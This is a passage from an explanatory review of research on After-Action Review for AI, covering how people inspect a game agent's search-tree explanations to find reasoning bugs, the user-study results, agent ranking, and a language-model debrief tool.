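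$$Q(s,a)=\min_{e}\,\max_{a'}\,\min_{e'}\,V(s''),$$

where $s''$ is the predicted state after both rounds and $V(s'')$ is the estimated chance of winning from there.

Mai and colleagues published a tree that shows the calculation for the 22nd decision of a game. After the agent's preferred purchase, four enemy replies would leave it with a 65%, 53%, 50% or 16% chance of winning. The agent assumes the worst, so it values the purchase at 16%, which was still higher than its three next-best options, at 11%, 8% and 8%. This is cautious, because the real enemy buys at the same time and cannot tailor its reply to the agent's purchase.

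The agent learned by playing against earlier versions of itself for two days. Lam and colleagues thought it was then probably better than most people with some experience of the game.

The value function comes from a Q-function that the agent learned by a model-free method. A 16% chance of winning is therefore much like a Q-value in 4-Towers, a learned number given without an explanation. The search shows how the agent used those numbers to reach a decision, but it does not explain the numbers. Participants noticed this, and one asked, "Where does the % come from?"

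### The search tree as an explanation

The search produces a tree with the current state at its root, possible purchases as branches and the predicted states that follow. The whole tree is a sound and complete explanation of the decision, but its 3,000 endpoints are too many for a person to read. The researchers therefore showed only a few branches, which kept the explanation sound but made it incomplete.

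Even a small part of the tree contains predictions that people can check without being better players than the agent. Lam and colleagues describe how five of the system's developers spent about four hours looking for errors in games the agent had lost. In one tree, the agent predicted that a base would regain health, which the rules forbid. In another, it predicted that the enemy would have immortals but no building that could produce them.

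Decision 20 in a game from the same paper can illustrate the inner loop, though the assessor's answers here are invented. When asked what should happen, she says the agent should buy banelings for the top lane because she expects enemy marines there. She then watches the agent add one marine building and one immortal building in that lane. When asked why it did this, she guesses that it is trying to build a mixed army.

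Now she opens the tree. The agent did expect the enemy to buy marine buildings, five more of them in the top lane. It also estimated an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base two rounds later. Marines beat immortals, so the immortal looks like a poor answer to them, but it makes more sense for an attack on a base. Asked what she would change, she might still prefer banelings or decide that the agent had the better idea. Either way, she can watch the next round to see whether the enemy buys those marine buildings. Reward bars don't allow this check because they forecast only points.

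### Study One: eleven people thinking aloud

Mai and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students who were familiar with real-time strategy games but had not studied AI. Each student worked one-on-one with a researcher and thought aloud while reviewing a recorded game. The students went through the inner loop at every third decision and at the last one, the 22nd. The trees were on paper and showed the agent's four best purchases.

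The researchers sorted 750 remarks into Lim and Dey's question types. In the table, "model" means how the agent works in general, and "how to" means how to get a better result.

| Question to the participant | Remarks | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen in the next three rounds? | 122 | What could happen (58%), inputs (20%) |
| What actually happened? | 186 | Outputs (40%), inputs (28%) |
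| Why did the rounds happen that way? | 131 | Why did (24%), model (24%), outputs (23%) |
| Why did the agent do what it did? (after seeing the tree) | 197 | Inputs (30%), why did (28%) |
| What would you change? | 114 | How to (49%), inputs (33%) |

Mai and colleagues consider this variety a strength of AAR/AI, because each question led people to think about the agent in a different way. Some of the variety is unsurprising, since people asked what should happen will naturally talk about what could happen. But people may not think about reasons unless asked, and players in the group's earlier StarCraft study rarely mentioned them. In this study, 90 of the 112 remarks about reasons came in reply to the two "why" questions.

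The researchers also used Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning. Its six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. All 11 participants reached the fifth level at least once, and 10 reached the sixth. One participant reached the fifth level by calling a purchase of banelings "actually a really good decision" because of the damage that followed. Another reached the sixth by proposing to save a few minerals every round instead of saving them all in one.

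These levels are less impressive than they sound, partly because the procedure asks people whether they would let the agent decide for them and what they would change. A participant who answers those questions is likely to evaluate something and propose something. The taxonomy also classifies thinking by kind, not by correctness, so someone who rejects a good decision for a bad reason still counts as evaluating.

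Some participants were confident about things the tree could not show. One felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another saw a plan for the whole game, although the agent looked only two rounds ahead. The researchers had hoped that giving the agent a model of the game would help people form a coherent picture of the agent, but some people thought it was more coherent than it was.

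Many participants said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. Only one said the questions had not helped, explaining that his or her experience with strategy games was enough to understand the agent. Others found parts of the procedure repetitive. These opinions are hard to evaluate without a comparison group that reviewed the same game without the questions. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues later made that comparison in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*.

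The procedure might help partly because people explain events to themselves before they see the agent's explanation, and self-explanation is known to improve learning. The study did not test this step separately. University of Warwick's *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* describes a later tool that does some of this explaining for people. After people and AI agents have worked together in Minecraft, the tool uses a language model to interpret what happened.

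### Study Two: two views of one agent

In the second study, reported in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) put the tree on a screen and let people expand it. They randomly divided 22 students into two groups of 11. The model-based group saw the agent's five best purchases, the strongest enemy reply to each and the states the agent predicted. The model-free group saw only the top of the same tree, which contained the current state and the agent's possible purchases with their values. Everyone reviewed seven decisions that had a large effect on the game, which the agent won at decision 37.

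Both groups saw the same agent, so everyone judged the same moves. Two separately trained agents would have played differently, and one might have been easier to follow for that reason alone. But this means the study compares a longer explanation with a shorter one, not a model-based agent with a model-free one, so it cannot test the researchers' original suspicion about model-free agents. Even the values in the model-free view came from a search that looked two rounds ahead.

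The researchers went through people's written answers and counted the statements that clearly drew on the explanation.

| Type of statement | Model-free view | Model-based view |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: repeats what the explanation shows | 7 | 23 |
| Inference: draws a conclusion from it | 9 | 16 |
| Bug report: identifies a flaw in the agent's reasoning, or finds the explanation confusing | 4 | 9 |
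| Total | 20 | 48 |

In their retrospective, Dodge and colleagues add that 10 of the 11 people with the model-based view made at least one such statement, compared with 5 of the 11 with the model-free view. Those who made any averaged 4.8 and 4.0 statements, respectively, so most of the difference in the totals comes from how many people used the explanation at all. If the two views worked equally well, a gap this large in the number of people would occur by chance about one time in 16. The researchers considered the study too small for statistical comparisons.

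More than half of the extra statements (16 of 28) were observations, and a bigger tree gives people more to observe. The counts also don't show whether people understood the agent correctly. Participants predicted its moves, but Dodge and colleagues do not report how often the predictions were right, and they acknowledge that their studies provide little or no evidence of how accurate people's mental models were.

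The bug reports differed in kind as well as number. All four from the model-free group were objections to the agent's strategy, and three of those were about its failure to spend its minerals at round 36. The agent won one round later, so leaving them unspent may have done it no harm. People with the model-based view could also compare predictions with what happened. One wrote, "Only 2 immortals were created. Prediction of marines was wrong."

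Dodge and colleagues see this ability to prove the agent wrong as a key strength of model-based explanations. It is an advantage, but a wrong prediction does not always mean the agent's reasoning was flawed. Minimax search assumes the enemy will make the move that hurts the agent most, so a weaker move will contradict the search tree even if the agent reasoned perfectly. An impossible prediction, such as a base regaining health, is a flaw whatever the enemy does.

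Screen recordings showed that ten participants, five in each group, only moved around the tree and zoomed in or out. The others in the model-free group added 155 purchases to the display. Those in the model-based group added 68 purchases and opened 50 branches to see further into the future, but one person was responsible for more than half of this activity.

Participants could find mistakes without expanding the tree. The participant who noticed the wrong prediction about marines never expanded it, and neither did another who reported several prediction errors. About half of the participants saw only the branches that the researchers had chosen to show at the start. One drawback of that choice is that the initial display was not designed to show what would have happened if the agent had spent all its minerals, as several people thought it should have.

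Fifteen of the 22 participants filled in the NASA workload questionnaire. The model-free group had higher median ratings for mental demand (14.5 against 11) and effort (15.5 against 13), while the model-based group had a higher median rating for frustration (9 against 3). Time pressure was the same in both groups.

In 4-Towers, people who saw reward bars had reported more mental demand, but here the people who saw the longer tree reported less. Perhaps the tree saved them the work of imagining what would happen next, but its layout annoyed them. Some participants complained that they could not remember which shape stood for which unit, or that related boxes were too far apart. But there were so few answers that one or two people could have changed these medians considerably.

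## Testing the review procedure: can people find the agent's errors?

Khanna and colleagues tested whether After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI) helps people assess an agent better. They showed two groups the same game and explanations, had only one group follow AAR/AI, and counted how many of the agent's errors each person found.

The researchers were interested in errors of reasoning, which they call faults or bugs, and not just in bad moves. An agent can make a good purchase for a bad reason, and the same reasoning may lose it the next game. Participants looked for bugs in the agent's search tree.

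### Sixty-five players and ten bugs

The 65 participants had all played real-time strategy games for at least 10 hours, and none had taken a class in AI. The researchers assigned 33 to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the comparison group by coin toss. Participants joined by video call in sessions of up to seven people, starting with a tutorial of 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers told them that the agent would lose and asked them to find "problems" in what it did. They deliberately left the word undefined and said that anything a participant thought was a problem counted.

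The game, Tug-of-War, paused at decisions 8 and 15. Each time, all participants predicted which lane the agent would build in and what it would buy, watched what it did, and then opened the tree. They clicked on whatever looked wrong and described it. They had between 10 and 40 minutes for each decision.

Each of the two trees contained five bugs. Of the ten bugs, five were in the transition model, which predicts the next state, and five were in the value function, which estimates the chance of winning.

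Anyone who knows the rules can find one of the state-prediction bugs, at decision 8, by counting immortals. The enemy had just bought its only building for producing them. A building makes one unit per round, so the enemy could have at most one immortal in the next state, but the tree showed two.

An outcome-prediction bug in the same tree took more judgement to spot. The tree predicted a better than 99% chance of winning if the agent's next purchase included one marine building, but a 0.1% chance if it included two. No rule forbids this, but buying one more of the cheapest building should not turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss. The win chances for the two sides had evidently been reversed.

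### Recall and precision

The researchers scored the reports on recall and precision, two standard measures in machine learning. Recall is what share of the bugs a person found, and precision is what share of that person's reports identified a bug.

A participant could earn one point for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the bug, with half a point for a partial description. Each bug was therefore worth 2 points, and all ten were worth 20. Reporting the same bug twice earned nothing extra. If $P$ is a participant's total points and $n$ is the number of reports, then

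$$\text{recall}=\frac{P}{2\times 10},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{P}{2n}.$$

Suppose a participant submits eight reports. One marks and fully describes the impossible immortals, for 2 points. Another marks the reversed win chances but only partly describes them, for 1.5 points. A third reports the immortals again, and the other five concern things not on the researchers' list. The total is 3.5 points, so recall is 3.5/20, or 17.5%, and precision is 3.5/16, or about 22%.

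If she had stopped after the two good reports, her recall would have been the same but her precision would have been 3.5/4, or 87.5%. Someone who reported nearly everything on the screen could have high recall and very low precision. A procedure that helps people find bugs should raise recall without lowering precision much.

### Three times the recall, from a low base

| Measure (average per person) | AAR/AI | Comparison | p |
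|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, all bugs | 23.3% | 8.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Recall, state-prediction bugs | 25.8% | 8.6% | < 0.001 |
| Recall, outcome-prediction bugs | 20.8% | 7.5% | 0.0035 |
| Precision, all bugs | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

The AAR/AI group had about three times the recall of the comparison group, a large standardised effect (1.12). For each of the ten bugs, more people in the AAR/AI group than in the comparison group found it. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 22 percentage points for the difference in recall, or roughly one to two extra bugs out of ten.

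Even so, people using AAR/AI missed over three-quarters of the bugs. Their average score was equivalent to finding 2.3 of the ten bugs, compared with 0.8 in the comparison group. Some did far better, such as P130, who scored 14 of the 20 points.

The evidence that AAR/AI raised precision is weaker. The effect size was 0.51, and multiplying the p-value by three, to allow for the tests of reports, recall and precision, would raise it to 0.14. But precision at least didn't fall, even though people submitted twice as many reports. The AAR/AI group submitted 6.9 more reports per person and found the equivalent of 1.5 more bugs, so about 22% of the extra reports identified bugs. If the procedure had just made people less selective, the extra reports should have been less accurate than the rest, which would have lowered precision.

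The researchers invited people to report anything they considered a problem, but counted a report as correct only if it matched one of the ten bugs. Some of the four in five reports that didn't match may therefore have been fair complaints about the agent's strategy.

Khanna and colleagues write that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug. But their figure, 5.9, is an average ratio of *odds*, the number of people who found a bug divided by the number who did not. If 8% of the comparison group found a bug, six times the odds would mean that about 34% of the AAR/AI group found it, which is about four times the comparison group's share. The ratio of average recall, about three, is a better measure of how much more the AAR/AI group found.

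### What produced the gain?

Khanna and colleagues stress that the only difference between the groups was AAR/AI. That is true, but AAR/AI was a bundle of several things:

| Part of the task | AAR/AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the agent's purchase | Yes | Yes |
| Say what the agent did | Yes | Yes |
| Say why it did so and what to change | Yes | No |
| Explain each problem | What, why and what to change | One description |
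| Label each problem | Optional | No |
| Move around the tree | Finish one row before starting another | Freely |

Both groups predicted the agent's move before they saw it, so prediction cannot explain the difference between them. The comparison group went through much of the procedure's first half, including the tutorial on the rules and objectives. The experiment therefore tested the later questions, the labels and the rule about rows, but not whether the earlier steps are worth doing.

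Requiring people in the AAR/AI group to finish one row of the tree before starting another may have mattered a lot. Each row showed one purchase the agent had considered and what might follow, with five rows at each decision. People could start with any row, but the rule made them less likely to skip from one eye-catching number to another. Everyone in that group submitted at least nine reports, close to one for each of the ten rows, while three-quarters of the comparison group submitted eight or fewer.

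Some participants seem to have used the report form as a checklist. The AAR/AI group applied 70 labels such as "no problem" or "ignore this" to places they had checked and found no problem with. Khanna and colleagues do not say whether they counted these labels as reports. If they did, the group flagged fewer than 13.2 problems per person, and its precision was somewhat higher than 17.9%.

A plain checklist might therefore have produced much of the gain, even without questions about the agent's reasons. The researchers could test this with a third group that works through the tree row by row but writes only one description of each problem. A fourth group could answer all the questions while moving around the tree freely.

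The labels are another possible cause. The researchers added them to the procedure's original seven steps after noticing in pilot sessions that AAR/AI seemed to encourage consistent searching. People could write whatever labels they liked. Labels about AI concepts, such as "bad prediction", were correlated with higher scores (0.54), as were labels about counting (0.50) and the game (0.46). P128, for example, used the label "number" where the marines should have totalled nine but the display showed six.

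Khanna and colleagues suggest that labelling helped people explain the bugs to themselves and notice patterns. But finding bugs could easily have led people to write more informative labels. Someone who has found a miscount has a good reason to write "battlefield counting issues", while someone who has found nothing may write "bored", as one participant did. Asking only half of the AAR/AI group to write labels would have shown whether labelling helped.

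The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions (p = 0.025 and p = 0.013). Khanna and colleagues do not report the times in minutes, but the test results correspond to a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations at each decision. The extra time probably explains only part of the gain. If time and recall had a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 within each group, the extra time would account for roughly a third of the difference in recall. The group also spent some of that time writing answers instead of searching.

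Reviewing just two decisions took most of a two-hour session, so it would be useful to know which parts of the procedure to drop. Knowing that the full procedure works may still be enough for someone who only wants to adopt it.

### Workload

The researchers expected the extra questions to make the task more demanding, as reward bars had done in 4-Towers. They found no significant difference on any of the five workload dimensions they measured (p between 0.13 and 0.88). They left out physical demand because people took part from home.

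AAR/AI may still require extra effort. Fourteen people did not complete the questionnaire, which left 25 in one group and 26 in the other. With groups of that size, a difference has to be at least about 0.56 standard deviations to be significant. The increase in mental demand from reward bars in 4-Towers was 0.54, so an effect of that size would have fallen just short of significance here.

### Bigger bugs and a smaller tree

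All ten bugs began as real errors by the agent, but the researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in pilot sessions rarely noticed the originals. In one case, they put 21 of the agent's marines in a lane where it had only four marine buildings. To create the reversed win chances, they changed a predicted win into a predicted loss.

The one bug they left unchanged was a single missing marine. Purchases in one lane cannot affect the other, so three branches with identical purchases in the top lane should have shown identical armies there, but one branch had one marine fewer. Nobody in the comparison group found it. This is only one example, but it suggests that recall would be even lower for the errors an agent makes by itself.

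The researchers also limited the tree to five of the 20 purchases the agent had searched (the best two, the middle one and the worst two), and participants could not open the others. The researchers chose these branches and both decisions so that every bug would be visible. This kept the comparison fair, since both groups searched the same small area, but it meant that participants did not have to work out where to look.

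Other conditions made the task harder than it might be in practice. Two hours was probably too short, and nobody told participants what kinds of error to look for. A reviewer with more time and a list of the game's rules might do much better.

Khanna and colleagues motivate the study with people who must decide when to override an AI, such as a test pilot, but the experiment didn't test such decisions. A person could find several bugs and still not know when to rely on the agent, because some bugs have no effect on its choices. One of the ten bugs was in the lowest-ranked purchase shown, where overestimating its chance of winning may not have changed what the agent bought.

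### Deciding where to look

The developers in the case study by Lam and colleagues had to choose which decisions to review. They started with 13 games the agent had lost. Reviewing decisions early in a game was unproductive because nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The developers had more success with decisions just before the agent's estimate dropped suddenly, and with those where the estimates varied sharply between purchases.

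At one of these decisions, they found that the agent had kept planning after its own base had fallen. It assigned some chance of winning to an impossible position, which made a losing purchase look better than it was.

Most of the bugs were easy to describe in general terms, so the developers could write a program to look for similar ones. They searched every tree from six lost games for a base that regained health. In four of the games, the agent's last decision before losing included a prediction that a base would regain health, sometimes by more than 10%.

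The error may not have caused the losses. The agent may simply make it when it is already losing. A base about to fall has very little health left, and the developers thought the agent had seen too few such situations in training. Running the same search on games the agent narrowly won would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Khanna and colleagues used scripts of this kind to collect the bugs for their experiment. A script can check thousands of branches for a known error far more reliably than a person can. People are more useful for noticing new kinds of error, but the experiment did not measure this separately. A second example of an impossible army counted as much toward the recall score as the first.

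Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues extended AAR/AI in *Why did my AI agent lose?* to help people choose which decisions to review. Their interface repeats the AAR/AI questions at three levels. The user starts with the whole game, using charts of each base's health, the armies in each lane and the agent's estimated chances of winning. She then picks a decision, predicts what the agent will do and watches the replay. Finally, she opens the tree to see why the agent acted as it did.

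They illustrate this with an invented user, Jane, in a scenario based on what they had found in their agent. The charts show that the agent's bottom base began to lose health at decision 13, and that the enemy had been gaining an advantage in that lane since decision 11. The enemy had bought nine marines there, while the agent had predicted a single immortal. At the next decision, the agent spent its money in the top lane. The tree shows that the agent estimated its chance of winning at 98% or 99% for most purchases, so Jane concludes that it had detected the threat but underestimated it.

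At decision 13, Jane finds two purchases that differ by one marine. The agent estimates a 98.7% chance of winning after one purchase and 0.5% after the other. This resembles the reversed win chances in the experiment, so bugs that large can occur without being exaggerated. Jane blames the transition model, but Khanna and colleagues classify the similar bug in their experiment as a value function error, so it isn't obvious which part of the agent is at fault, even in a scenario the designers wrote.

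Tabatabai and colleagues demonstrated the three-level interface but did not test it with users. In the demonstration, Jane finds what the designers already knew was there. XAITK's *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool's page in the online software collection, describes a video of two such cases. The page states a belief that the benefits extend to other domains, but the interface works only with Tug-of-War.

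### Ranking six agents

People may also need to choose between several agents, for instance when they can't afford the best self-driving car and have to settle for the second or third best. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) adapted AAR/AI to this task. Ten people ranked six agents that played four-in-a-row on a 9-by-4 board.

The researchers trained one agent and made the others by copying its neural network and adding random noise to one layer of each copy. They call these copies mutants, after a software testing method in which programmers introduce small errors on purpose. To establish the true ranking, they had every pair of agents play 1,000 games. The original won 4,470 of its 5,000 games, and the worst mutant won 503.

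Participants watched the agents play and could choose among three displays of the agents' scores. They answered the AAR/AI questions after each game instead of after each decision. The researchers left out the question about what should happen, because the answer would always have been that the agent should win.

Two of the ten participants ranked all six agents correctly. Together, the participants got 29 of 60 placements right, compared with about 10 expected from random ranking. Of the 31 wrong placements, 23 were only one place off. Seven participants correctly identified the best agent and seven the worst, but most had trouble with the two in the middle.

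These are good results, but AAR/AI and the displays may have contributed little to them. Participants could see who won each game, and the original agent beat the worst mutant 975 times out of 1,000, so a few games between those two would usually be enough to rank them. To measure what the explanations and questions added, the researchers would need a group that only watched the games. They describe the study as qualitative and were mainly interested in how people went about the task.

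Participants used the displays very differently. P04 found one display familiar from sports graphics and used almost nothing else for over an hour, while P09 spent long periods with one display before switching to another. Both ranked the agents perfectly. This supports giving people a choice of explanations, though two people are too few to show that the choice helped.

### A language model in the debrief

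In AAR/AI, people have to find the answers to their questions in a replay and a tree. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes a tool from MIT Lincoln Laboratory that lets people ask a language model instead.

A person and an AI agent have 15 minutes to build a house together in Minecraft. Afterwards, the person can watch a video of the game from both points of view and type questions to GPT-4. With each question, GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the agents, a log of what happened, and the point in the video that the person is watching, but not the video itself.

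Suppose the agent keeps chopping wood when the person already has enough to finish the house. The person can ask which phase of its plan the agent was in. One of the two available agents follows a hand-written decision tree, and its log records which branch was active, so GPT-4 can read the actual reason from the log. The other agent is run by a language model, and its log contains the conversation and the commands it issued, which may not show why it chose them. For that agent, GPT-4 could give a plausible reason that has little to do with the actual cause, as experts can when they explain AlphaStar's moves.

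The researchers are aware of this risk and cite an earlier study in which a language model explained a robot's behaviour from its logs clearly but not always accurately. A wrong answer from the tool may be harder to spot than an error in a search tree, where anyone can detect an impossible army by counting. The tool also lets people ask for an explanation straight away, whereas AAR/AI has them write down their own first.

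The 2025 paper presents a working tool and a plan for testing it, but no results from users. In the planned experiment, people would build three houses with the agent and use the tool after each one, while a comparison group would not use it. The researchers might also introduce random faults into what the agent perceives, decides or does, and see whether people can tell why it misbehaves. That would be a good test because the researchers could check people's explanations against a known cause.

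The agenda of MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026) lists a talk by two of the paper's authors on a "Debrief Engine" for AI teammates. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes how the laboratory has also adapted the idea for the US Air Force. ARCADE is an assistant that answers pilots' questions about what an uncrewed aircraft did on a mission, as the aircraft's own pilot would if it had one.

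The laboratory has delivered a prototype to an experimental unit in Nevada for user testing but has published no results. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, expects it to save time in debriefs, where pilots may ask dozens of questions. Andrew Heier, who leads the project, says pilots will adopt it only if they trust it. He lists false statements by the language model among the obstacles.
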